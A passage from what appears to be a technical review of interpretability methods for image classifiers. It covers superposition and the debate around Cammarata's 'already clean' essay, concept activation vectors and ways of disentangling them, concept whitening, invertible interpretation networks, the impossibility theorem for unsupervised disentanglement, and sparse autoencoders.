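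All of this depends on generated pictures, so if the generator seldom produces a certain background or watermark, raising a unit that responds to it will not visibly change the picture. The regression also adds some uncertainty, because raising one unit while holding the other 2,047 fixed can create a combination of activations that no real picture causes.

### The cat-and-car unit and superposition

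The best-known unit that resists a simple label is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called it polysemantic because it responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Units like this were a serious obstacle to their plan to explain a network unit by unit and connection by connection. They hoped it would be possible to "unfold" such a network into pure features.

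Superposition became the leading explanation. A network may need to represent many more features than it has units, and it can do so by giving each feature its own combination of units. If a layer has four units and each feature activates a different pair, the layer can represent six features, because there are six possible pairs. Cat faces might activate units 1 and 2, and car fronts units 1 and 3. Unit 1 then responds to two unrelated features, but the pair of active units still identifies which one is present.

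This works as long as few features occur together. If a picture shows a cat in front of a car, units 1, 2 and 3 are all active, and a later layer that responds to units 2 and 3 will detect snow that isn't there. If cats and cars each appear independently in one picture out of a hundred, this mistake happens in one picture out of ten thousand. Such errors are rare enough to tolerate when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most pictures.

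A polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition, however. In the wolf example, u1 and u2 both respond to shape and snow, but there are only two features for the two units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by directions rather than units. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and some decoder can still recover each feature to a given accuracy. The directions for shape and snow, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, so rotating the axes separates them completely. The directions for cat and car, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), are only 60 degrees apart, and no rotation can give each of the six features its own axis in a layer with four units.

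This difference matters when one tests a diagnosis by removing a direction. Removing the snow direction from the wolf classifier leaves the shape signal intact. In the four-unit layer, removing the cat direction also removes a quarter of the car signal, so a drop in the car score would not show that the classifier had used cats to recognise cars.

It also affects how one can read features. Shi and colleagues describe two sparse features stored in a single dimension, for example one as positive values and the other as negative values. Setting negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare enough, but any linear readout misses at least half of the variance of each. A researcher who fits only linear readouts may thus conclude that the network represents a feature poorly even though its later layers can recover it well.

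Many published cases of units that respond to several features don't establish why they do. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) found such units in image encoders used with language models and took them as strong evidence of superposition, but a simple rotation would also produce them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, makes the same point about such units in general. It adds that dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition, so their success doesn't establish superposition either.

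### Cammarata's case against superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew the interpretation he had helped make famous. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks, and presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. He argues that InceptionV1 looked tangled because faults in its architecture made the later layers learn badly, and weak tools for inspecting units made the result look even worse than it was.

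The argument about tools concerns the synthetic pictures researchers use to see what a unit responds to. An algorithm starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the unit is as active as possible. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, reports that the many cats and dogs in ImageNet pulled these pictures towards whiskers and fur, whatever the unit detected. Cammarata's team changed the algorithm to follow the activations that real pictures cause. They also examined what drives each unit to its most negative values.

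With these changes, the cat-and-car unit turned out to respond to V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels push its activation in the opposite direction. The "V shape" label is convincing because it also covers the flames and water jets, which no one would expect from "cat" or "car". A label chosen after the fact to fit only cats and cars would prove little, since almost any two things have some property in common.

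The other classic case was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog units, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads out that combination. According to 高, tracing and ablating the circuit showed that the supposed dog units respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, a property shared by the fronts of cars and the faces of dogs. The signal then passes into separate circuits for cars and dogs.

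The more important evidence comes from modified networks. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. Cammarata finds 99 to 100 percent of the last-layer units easy to interpret in a version with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader units, not units that combined unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one unit for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car.

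高 describes a harsher test of the same idea. Cammarata reduced one layer, called 3b, from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten units were interpretable, though they should have been heavily mixed if a shortage of units causes superposition. One unit covered curves and rings, replacing ten earlier units that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a unit extends from its first concept to a related one, then to one related to the second. 高 gives the example of a unit that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and, after several such steps, responds to dogs in flower fields and to broccoli. Each step makes sense, but someone who sees only the first and last concepts would call the unit polysemantic.

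### How far the argument reaches

The modified networks show that an image classifier of this kind can have readable units almost throughout its last layer, which few researchers would have predicted. But Cammarata reports that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained, even if the mess consists of units extending into neighbouring concepts. Anyone diagnosing an existing classifier with that architecture still has to deal with these layers.

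The experiment on layer 3b is weaker evidence against widespread superposition than it appears. Superposition is useful for features that are absent from most images, but nearly all images contain curves. Packing curve detectors into overlapping directions would cause constant interference, so this layer would likely merge them into broader units even if superposition is common elsewhere. Repeating the experiment in a deep layer would be more informative, because features there, such as particular breeds or objects, are rare.

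A unit can also be readable without being disentangled in the way a diagnosis requires. Suppose a wolf classifier has a unit for pointed shapes, which responds to the wolf's ears and to the fir trees behind it. The label "pointed shapes" is accurate, but the unit combines a core feature (the ears) with a spurious one (the trees), so its contribution to the wolf score doesn't show which of them was responsible.

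Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises several broader objections that *MIT Technology Review* had collected from critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the leading models, though this has little bearing on a 2014 image classifier. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of units matter remains an open question.

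Older counts from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, fall between the two positions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* sampled 50 units from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder. The researchers could interpret 76 percent of them, give or take roughly 12 percentage points because the sample was small. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes many such units as "multi-faceted" because they respond to several distinct cases that share an abstract theme. Whether such a unit has one concept or several depends on how broad a concept may be, so any percentage of "clean" units also depends on that choice.

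### Evidence for superposition in image models

The clearest evidence that superposition can happen comes from small artificial networks, where researchers choose the features and can see in the weights how those features share units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of a language model, concludes from these experiments that superposition definitely occurs in at least some situations. Nobody knows the true list of features in a trained image classifier, so the evidence there has to be indirect.

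Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, looked for superposition by training the same architecture twice on ImageNet from different random starting points. If both networks learn the same features but distribute them differently over their units, the units of one network should correlate poorly with those of the other, but the features should correlate well once separated. For example, a unit that carries one feature correlates at only 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with a unit that mixes the same feature equally with two others.

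They first confirmed this in artificial networks that had to store 64 sparse features in 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks with different starting points combined the features differently. Sparse autoencoders considerably improved the match between the two networks with 16 and 32 units, but worsened it with 8 units, possibly because the two networks had stored different features.

The trained classifiers gave a similarly mixed result. In a deep layer of ResNet-50, the latents of the sparse autoencoders matched better across the two networks than the units did. The same was true of both layers that Longon and colleagues tested in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with a larger gain in the deeper one. In the intermediate layer of ResNet-50, the latents matched worse than the units. Longon and colleagues suggest that features there are simple enough to be separate already, so the autoencoder's errors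 outweigh its benefits. This would also fit Cammarata's readable layer of curve detectors.

These results are good evidence that the features two classifiers share do not always correspond to single units in deep layers, but they are weaker evidence for superposition. Two networks that rotated the same few features differently would show the same pattern, even if they had enough units to give each feature its own. So might two networks whose units started with the same concepts and then extended to different ones, as Cammarata describes. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe superposition directly in these networks, and that the autoencoder might be constructing new features instead of recovering existing ones.

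### The replies from language-model research

Most of the debate and new data since October have concerned language models. Cammarata's most quoted number is a preliminary estimate that about 90 percent of the "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. The two poles need separate labels because they can represent different features, as in the cat-and-car unit, which has V shapes at one end and round shapes at the other.

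Two papers had supported the idea before the essay appeared. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with sparse autoencoders. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical paper on another language model. They switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the model's expert layers at each step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had one dominant function, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

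A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open language models. Larger models needed more neurons for each word or word fragment, though a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read that many labels for a single prediction. The problem is less severe for image classifiers because they are usually much smaller. ResNet-50, for example, has 2,048 units in its penultimate layer.

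*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) separates what makes a neuron active from what it then contributes to the output, two questions that the word "polysemantic" tends to merge. In the language model Llama 3.1, one neuron is active for two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel, and it promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. The same distinction applies to image classifiers, where Network Dissection measures only what makes a unit active. A unit that is active for both snow and white vans might have a consistent but wrong effect, raising the wolf score in both cases.

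Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that the answer depends on the part of the network. A transformer's residual stream is a running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results. Linsefors expects superposition in this stream, where a lot of information has to share limited space, but not in the neurons that compute the results, because interference would cause too much noise. The argument is about transformers in general, and vision transformers have the same two parts. Longon and colleagues took their ViT activations from the outputs that feed into the stream, so their evidence for superposition and the evidence for readable neurons may both be correct.

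The objection that bears most directly on diagnosis concerns the choice of test inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that a neuron may look simple on ordinary text but behave differently on unusual text, and asks for tests on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns absent from the model's training data. For an image classifier, the equivalent would be pictures with watermarks, odd backgrounds or planted triggers. These are rare in a collection like Broden, so a unit's label may fit every test picture and still be incomplete.

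Even a complete set of correct unit labels would miss any feature spread over many units, because each of those units could have its own sensible label.

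## Separating features with labelled concepts

A feature spread over many units may still lie along a single direction in a layer's activation space, and researchers can use labelled pictures to look for that direction without inspecting the units one by one. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard tool for this, the concept activation vector (CAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

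### Fitting a vector and testing a class against it

To fit a CAV for "striped", a researcher takes three steps.

1. **Collect examples.** Gather pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one of the original experiments.
2. **Record the activations.** Run both sets through the trained network and keep the activations of one layer.
3. **Separate the two sets.** Train a linear classifier to tell the striped activations from the random ones. It assigns a weight to each unit, and the list of weights is the CAV. This vector stands at right angles to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped side.

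The trained network stays as it is, and the concept need not be one of its classes.

The next step is to measure how the class score reacts to a small move along the vector. For a CAV v of length 1, the sensitivity is

S = ∇score · v,

where ∇score lists the derivative of the class score with respect to each unit. In the wolf classifier this list is (0.990, −0.141) for every picture, and the snow direction is (1, −1)/√2. The sensitivity to snow is therefore (0.990 + 0.141)/√2 = 0.8, which is exactly the weight of snow in the score.

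In a deeper network the derivative differs from picture to picture, so Kim and colleagues summarise it for a whole class. Their TCAV score ("testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive. Because the score depends only on the sign of S, shape, snow and a feature with a weight of 0.001 would all score 1 for "wolf".

Even a random set of pictures yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore refit each CAV many times, typically 500, with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, they used this test to reject a high score of "dotted" for zebras. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that a CAV depends on which random pictures one draws and on chance in the classifier's training, so a single fit is unreliable.

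In two widely used classifiers, TCAV confirmed that stripes were important for classifying zebras and red for classifying fire engines. It also linked the concept "female" to the class "apron", which is probably a spurious feature. To test the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether a network had relied on the object or the text. All four networks relied mainly on the object for cabs, while for cucumbers, the networks trained with more wrong captions relied more on the object. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns.

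### Why beard and necktie get nearly the same vector

The captions and objects in that experiment are easy to tell apart. Concepts that occur together are harder, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose a beard moves a layer's activations by (1, 0) and a necktie moves them by (0, 1), so the network encodes the two at right angles. Suppose also that we have 200 portraits, half with a beard and half with a necktie, and that we use the simplest kind of CAV, the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it.

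| Both | Beard only | Necktie only | Neither | Beard vector | Necktie vector | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 90° |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) | 0.88 | 28° |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 | (1, 0.9) | (0.9, 1) | 0.99 | 6° |

In the last row, 95 percent of the bearded men wear a necktie, compared with 5 percent of the other people. The beard vector includes this difference of 0.9, although the network's encoding is the same in all three rows.

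A trained linear classifier could avoid this mistake here, because the first coordinate alone identifies every beard. But real activations are noisy, which makes a necktie useful extra evidence of a beard. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how much CAVs depend on such evidence. They fitted CAVs for 148 kinds of object in a late layer of ResNet-50 and collected pictures that each CAV wrongly accepted. They then trained a second CAV on these errors, without any pictures of the object. It still recognised the object with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary CAV and 50 percent for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a CAV represents the concept it is named after.

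In a diagnosis, this produces false alarms. Suppose a classifier's score depends only on beards, so that its derivative is (1, 0). With the vectors from the last row of the table, scaled to length 1, its sensitivity is 0.74 to beards and 0.67 to neckties. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, produced the same error in a skin-cancer classifier. They pasted the outline of a microscope lens into test pictures but not into the training pictures, so the classifier could not have learned to treat the lens as a sign of melanoma. CAV-based scores still gave the lens substantial importance. Another common measure, the accuracy of a linear classifier for the lens, gave it more importance the more often it appeared on melanomas in the test pictures.

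One remedy is to choose the pictures more carefully. Delzer and Bender recommend fitting the vector of a suspected spurious feature on pictures of a single class. For instance, comparing wolves on snow with wolves on grass keeps wolf shape out of the snow vector if the two groups are otherwise alike. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that a concept's position in the picture can also influence a CAV, so the examples should show the concept in varied places.

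Another remedy is to estimate all the vectors together. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, predict the activations from all concept labels in one regression:

activations = constant + b1·(beard) + b2·(necktie) + …

Each vector b then describes what its concept adds when the other labels stay the same. In the portrait example, joint regression returns (1, 0) and (0, 1) even in the last row, because ten pictures show one feature without the other. In a test with 256 visual concepts and an image encoder, switching from mean differences to joint regression lowered the typical overlap between vectors (the root mean square of their cosines) from 0.171 to 0.111. About a third of the overlap therefore came from the fitting method, and the rest remained after controlling for the other labels.

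Rane and colleagues also analyse all concepts together, but they measure how much of a layer's variance each concept explains, given the others and the class. Their method gave the lens less than 1 percent in the last two layers when the classifier had not learned it. The lens's share of the importance at the output rose from about 0 to 43 percent across classifiers trained with it on increasing numbers of the melanomas. When two concepts explain the same variance, the method credits the stronger one. This suppresses false alarms but could also hide a weaker spurious feature that does contribute.

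### Forcing the vectors to right angles

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) modifies the concept activation vectors (CAVs) directly. The study used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes, some of which, such as beards and neckties, often occur together. CAVs for such attributes pointed in similar directions, while CAVs for attributes that rarely occur together, such as moustaches and make-up, pointed in opposite directions.

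Their method fits all CAVs at once and adds a penalty for every angle that is not a right angle:

loss = LCAV + α·‖CCᵀ − I‖².

LCAV measures how well the vectors match their concepts. Each row of C is one CAV of length 1, so the matrix CCᵀ contains the cosine of every pair. I is the identity matrix, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. When the beard and necktie vectors are 6 degrees apart, the penalty is 2 × 0.994² ≈ 1.98, and at 90 degrees it is 0. The weight of the penalty is α. A second version multiplies the penalty for chosen pairs by β, which can make it stricter or more lenient. Neither version changes the classifier.

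Erogullari and colleagues tested this on two standard convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, using CAVs from the last convolutional layer. One pair of networks recognised blond hair in CelebA. The other pair was trained on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds in 50 classes, which the researchers arranged so that 70 percent of the birds with a given beak had the same tail. After 300 rounds of fitting, the average overlap between vectors was zero or nearly zero for all four networks.

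They also checked whether the vectors still detected their concepts, using the AUROC, the probability that a random picture with the concept lies further along the vector than a random picture without it. The average AUROC mostly rose at first, then declined and settled slightly lower. It rose for some concepts and fell for others, and on VGG16 "pale skin" gained most and "young" lost most. Very large values of α ruined the vectors because the penalty then outweighed the match with the concepts.

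AUROC is a poor measure of purity here. A necktie is evidence of a beard in these pictures, so a beard vector contaminated with neckties may score higher than a purer one. Zhou and Gerych found such a trade-off with their own method, where mean differences scored 0.907 at recognising the named concepts and the separated vectors scored 0.868. A small drop in AUROC can therefore accompany successful separation, and a stable score doesn't prove that the vectors are pure.

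The experiment on removing a shortcut is more informative. Erogullari and colleagues stamped a date on 40 percent of the blond portraits and only 0.5 percent of the others. They also placed a white box in half of the dated pictures and a tenth of the undated ones, so that the vectors for date and box would overlap. A VGG16 trained on these pictures did badly when every test picture had a date, which confirms that it relied on the stamp. The researchers then tried one of several possible repairs, subtracting the activations along the date vector while the network ran. With the ordinary CAV, accuracy improved only slightly on dated pictures and fell considerably on clean ones because the subtraction also removed useful features. With the right-angled CAV, accuracy was good on both. A map of the pixels behind each vector also showed that the ordinary date vector responded to the box, while the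 right-angled one responded mainly to the date.

### When right angles are justified

A date stamp and a white box are almost entirely separate features, correlated here only because of the experimenters' choice. This matches the portrait example, where the network encodes beard and necktie at right angles and the overlap comes from the pictures. The nearest right-angled pair to (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) is (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the penalty recovers the true directions. In this case, the correlation in the data is the reason to impose right angles.

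But the network's encodings of two concepts may overlap. Suppose a beard moves the activations by (1, 0) and a necktie moves them by (0.6, 0.8), so the true directions are 53 degrees apart. Forcing them to be 90 degrees apart turns each about 18 degrees from its true direction, and subtracting the new beard direction then leaves about a third of the beard signal. Subtracting the true beard direction removes the whole beard signal, but also part of the necktie signal.

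*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) avoids this dilemma by giving each concept two vectors. The signal is the way the concept changes the activations, and the detector measures how strongly the concept is present. Only the detector has to be at right angles to the other concepts' signals. In the example, the beard detector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for a beard and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for a necktie. Subtracting the detector's output times the beard signal (1, 0) removes the beard and leaves the necktie intact, even though the two signals overlap.

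Right angles make even less sense for concepts that overlap in meaning. CelebA's attributes include "no beard" and "goatee", which should not both apply to the same picture. Their vectors ought to point in roughly opposite directions, but a penalty on all pairs pushes them to 90 degrees. Kim and colleagues considered it natural for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, to overlap, and even useful for comparing them. The version with β can relax the penalty for such pairs, but someone has to choose them.

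Zhou and Gerych's experiments give another reason not to treat the angle as the goal. They trained a small network on top of the frozen encoder to push mean-difference vectors apart. Those vectors separated, but the overlap between the jointly estimated vectors only fell from 0.111 to 0.109. Training on the jointly estimated vectors instead lowered their overlap to 0.057. It also improved retrieval of a picture by adding up ten of its attributes, with the right picture among the top five out of 278 in 73 percent of cases, up from 57 percent. The meaning of a low overlap therefore depends on which vectors are measured, and it is better to control for the other concepts before imposing any angle.

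### Concept whitening

The methods described so far leave the layer as it is and look for better directions in it. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) changes the layer so that labelled concepts lie along its axes. The method needs a classifier, its training images and a separate set of example images for each concept. The training images don't need concept labels.

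A new module replaces one of the classifier's normalisation layers and makes two changes to the activations. First it whitens them, which means that it shifts and mixes the units until each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. Rotating whitened activations keeps them white, so the module is free to choose a rotation. It looks for axes q1, …, qk that maximise

Σj (mean activation of concept j's examples along qj),

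with all axes at right angles. Training alternates between the ordinary classification task and this objective, with an update of the rotation every 20 batches.

Chen and colleagues tested the module on classifiers that recognise 365 kinds of place, using objects such as "airplane" and "bed" as concepts. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all four architectures, going from 54.7 to 54.9 percent in ResNet-50. In ResNet-18, the average cosine similarity between the representations of pictures of different concepts fell from 0.74 to 0.05. Training the original layer to classify the concepts, without whitening, left it at about 0.74, so a layer can recognise concepts well without separating them. To measure how much a classifier relied on a concept, the team shuffled the values on that concept's axis across pictures and recorded how much the error grew. The airplane axis mattered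 for "airfield" but not for "bedroom".

The method takes little computing, since an already trained classifier needs only one more pass through its training images. A bigger drawback for diagnosis is that this pass changes the classifier's weights, so the method suits developers who are willing to deploy the new version.

Correlated concepts are a problem here too, because whitening forces the readings of any two concepts to be uncorrelated. If beard and necktie have a correlation of 0.9, the best pair of axes can each correlate at only (√1.9 + √0.1)/2 ≈ 0.85 with their own concept. In convolutional layers, the module whitens across positions as well as pictures, so the limit depends on how often the two concepts occur at the same position. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for pairs such as airplane and sky, and suggest giving each group of related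 concepts several axes that are allowed to correlate with one another.

Zhou and Gerych add that each axis follows the average of its example pictures, so the airplane axis also picks up sky. In the second layer of ResNet18, the pictures furthest along this axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. Chen and colleagues read this as the layer's primitive version of an airplane. It could equally be a property of the examples, and the axis alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

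### Invertible interpretation networks

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, leave the classifier frozen and translate its activations into a new list of the same length. The list consists of one block of numbers per concept and a residual block for everything else. A second network, T, does the translation, and every step of it can run backwards. In a typical step, T splits the numbers into halves h1 and h2 and replaces h1 with

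h1·s(h2) + t(h2),

where s and t are small networks. Since h2 is still available, one can compute s and t again, subtract and divide, and recover h1 exactly. Translating back therefore restores the original activations and the original predictions.

The inputs are pairs of pictures that share a concept, such as two animals of the same species. When such pairs are hard to find, two sketches can define a concept. For "roundness", one sketch has round curves and the other has angular ones. A style-transfer program then redraws the training pictures in both styles.

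The objective treats all blocks as independent, normally distributed numbers. For a pair that shares concept F, block F should have a correlation of 0.9 between the two pictures, and every other block should have none. With activations x and y for the two pictures, the loss is

‖T(x)‖² + Σk≠F ‖T(y)k‖² + ‖T(y)F − 0.9·T(x)F‖²/(1 − 0.9²) − log|T′(x)| − log|T′(y)|.

The first two terms keep the numbers close to 0, and the third makes the shared block similar in both pictures. The last two contain the Jacobian determinant of T, which is the factor by which T stretches or shrinks space around each point, and stop T from shrinking everything to 0.

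Esser and colleagues applied this to a classifier that recognises handwritten digits in random colours with about 97 percent accuracy. They varied one block at a time, translated the result back and ran the rest of the classifier on it. Changing the colour block had almost no effect on the predicted digit, while changing the digit block had a large one. For a ResNet-50 trained on animal faces, changing the greyscale block did not affect the predictions, but changing the roundness block often did, which suggests that this classifier relies partly on the softness of contours.

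This method requires training a second network for each layer studied, and that network is large for the 2,048 units of ResNet-50. T is also nonlinear, so a concept has no fixed direction in the original layer, and its contribution can't be read from the class weights as it could in the wolf example.

These tests also left out the hard case, in which the concepts are correlated. The colours were random and therefore independent of the digits, as the objective assumes. On CelebA, the group trained T without concept labels and found a beard direction from the difference between averages. Adding a beard often turned a woman into a man. CelebA has hardly any pictures of women with beards from which T could have learned to separate beards from sex.

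A feature may also have disappeared before the layer under study. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer) extends the method to such cases by generating many different images that would all produce the same activations. Whatever varies among these images is information that the network has discarded by that layer.

### Features without a label

All of these methods depend on a list of concepts that someone has chosen. If a photographer's watermark isn't on the list, it has no CAV, and neither the right-angle penalty nor the joint regression can keep it out of the other vectors. Concept whitening leaves it on the unnamed axes or mixed into a named one. The invertible network preserves it, but most likely in the residual block with everything else that has no label.

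Rane and colleagues estimated that, in a network that predicts a person's age from a brain scan, 30 labelled concepts and the true age left about 22 percent of the variance in the predictions unexplained. The remainder may come from unlisted concepts or from listed ones that the network encodes nonlinearly, but the figure doesn't identify which concepts are responsible.

An incomplete list of concepts also distorts the vectors for the concepts it includes. In the portrait example, joint regression found the correct beard vector (1, 0) only because the pictures had necktie labels. Without those labels, it returns (1, 0.9), so the vector named "beard" has a necktie component that the researcher doesn't know about.

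## Separating features without labels

A method that needs no list of concepts could find a watermark that nobody thought to label. But it works only from the activations, which don't determine the features on their own, so the researcher has to assume something about the features, for example that only a few are present in any one picture.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can recover the factors behind a collection of pictures from the pictures alone, unless it makes further assumptions. Let the factors z = (z1, …, zd), with d > 1, be independent, so that their density is a product, p(z) = p(z1)·p(z2)·…·p(zd). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that

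∂fi(u)/∂uj ≠ 0 for all i and j and almost every u, and

P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u.

The inequality means that every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor, so f(z) is completely entangled. The equation means that f(z) still has the same distribution as z.

In the wolf example, suppose that shape a and snow s are independent and that each follows a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Their joint density is exp(−(a² + s²)/2)/2π, which depends only on a² + s². The mixtures u1 = (a + s)/√2 and u2 = (a − s)/√2 are a rotation of a and s, so u1² + u2² = a² + s², and u1 and u2 are also independent standard normal variables. A program that draws a and s at random and renders a picture from them therefore produces the same pictures, equally often, as one that draws u1 and u2, converts them into a and s, and then renders. Someone who sees only the pictures can't tell which program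 made them, yet a representation that separates a from s is disentangled for the first program and entangled for the second.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with an unlimited number of pictures. People prefer "shape" and "snow" to their sum and difference because they know something about wolves, and this knowledge is not part of the distribution of pictures.

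For factors that are not Gaussian, the proof stretches each factor until it is Gaussian, rotates the result, and then reverses the stretching. The resulting mixture is usually curved, so the proof usually does not cover methods that allow only straight (linear) mixtures. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, which a linear method can distinguish from the square and rule out.

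The theorem covers independent, continuous factors and puts no limit on how they produce the pictures. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors. They also stress that real pictures may have structure that a suitable method could use, so disentanglement without labels may still work in practice.

Sparsity is one such structure. Suppose most pictures contain neither wolves nor snow, and the rest contain one or both, each at strength 1. For a snowfield, the separated code has a total size of |a| + |s| = 1, while the mixed code has |u1| + |u2| = 1.41, so a method that minimizes the total will choose a and s. For a wolf on snow, the totals are 2 and 1.41, so it will choose the mixed code. Over the whole collection, the mixed code has the smaller total if more than about 41 percent of the pictures with at least one feature contain both. Sparsity thus gets around the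 theorem, but it can favor the mixed code in the same kind of collection that produces a snow-based wolf classifier.

### A comparison of 12,000 trained models

Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six kinds of variational autoencoder, six strengths of the pressure towards disentanglement, seven sets of simple images and 50 random seeds, which set the starting values and other chance elements of training. They computed six disentanglement scores for each model.

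On average, the type of autoencoder explained only 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Type and regularization strength together explained 59 percent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 percent. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Reconstruction error and the other quantities available without labels did not reliably predict the disentanglement scores, so researchers could not rely on them to identify the good runs. Using the same disentanglement score for both datasets, settings that had worked well on one did at least as well as a random choice on the other in only 59.3 percent of trials, where chance would be 50 percent. Higher scores also did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed to learn the factors afterwards.

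These models learned their representations from scratch, whereas a diagnosis starts from a layer already trained on class labels. The percentages therefore don't carry over to classifiers, but the theorem applies to any method that uses only a layer's activations.

### Principal components, independent components and non-negative parts

Several older methods write activations as combinations of directions, and they differ in what they assume.

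**Principal component analysis** assumes that features are perpendicular, uncorrelated and important in proportion to their variance. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. If wolves usually stand on snow, the top component in the wolf example is u1, which mixes shape and snow. If shape and snow are uncorrelated and equally variable, any two perpendicular directions fit equally well.

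**Independent component analysis** assumes that the activations are a linear mixture of statistically independent, non-Gaussian features. These assumptions rule out both the curved mixtures and the rotated Gaussian, so the method can recover the original features, except for their order and scale. The independence assumption fails when features are correlated, for example when the wolves in the images usually stand on snow.

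**Non-negative matrix factorisation** assumes that features add up and never cancel. It describes each picture's activations as a sum of non-negative parts, so it applies only to layers without negative values. It can't process u2 in the wolf example, which is negative for an empty snowfield.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) treats the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a newer member of this family. Principal component analysis and the standard form of independent component analysis find at most as many directions as a layer has units, which is too few for a layer with superposition. An SAE can find many more because it assumes that features are sparse, not that their directions are at right angles or that they are independent.

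### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of activations for one picture. The SAE rewrites it as a list z of latents, which is usually longer than x but mostly zero.

1. **Encode.** Calculate a score for every latent, r = Wenc·(x − b) + c. The matrix Wenc contains the encoder's weights, b is a fixed offset for the activations, and c contains one constant per latent.
2. **Apply the sparsity rule.** An L1 autoencoder sets negative scores to zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
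3. **Decode.** Reconstruct the activations as x̂ = Wdec·z + b. Each column of Wdec is the direction of one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary.
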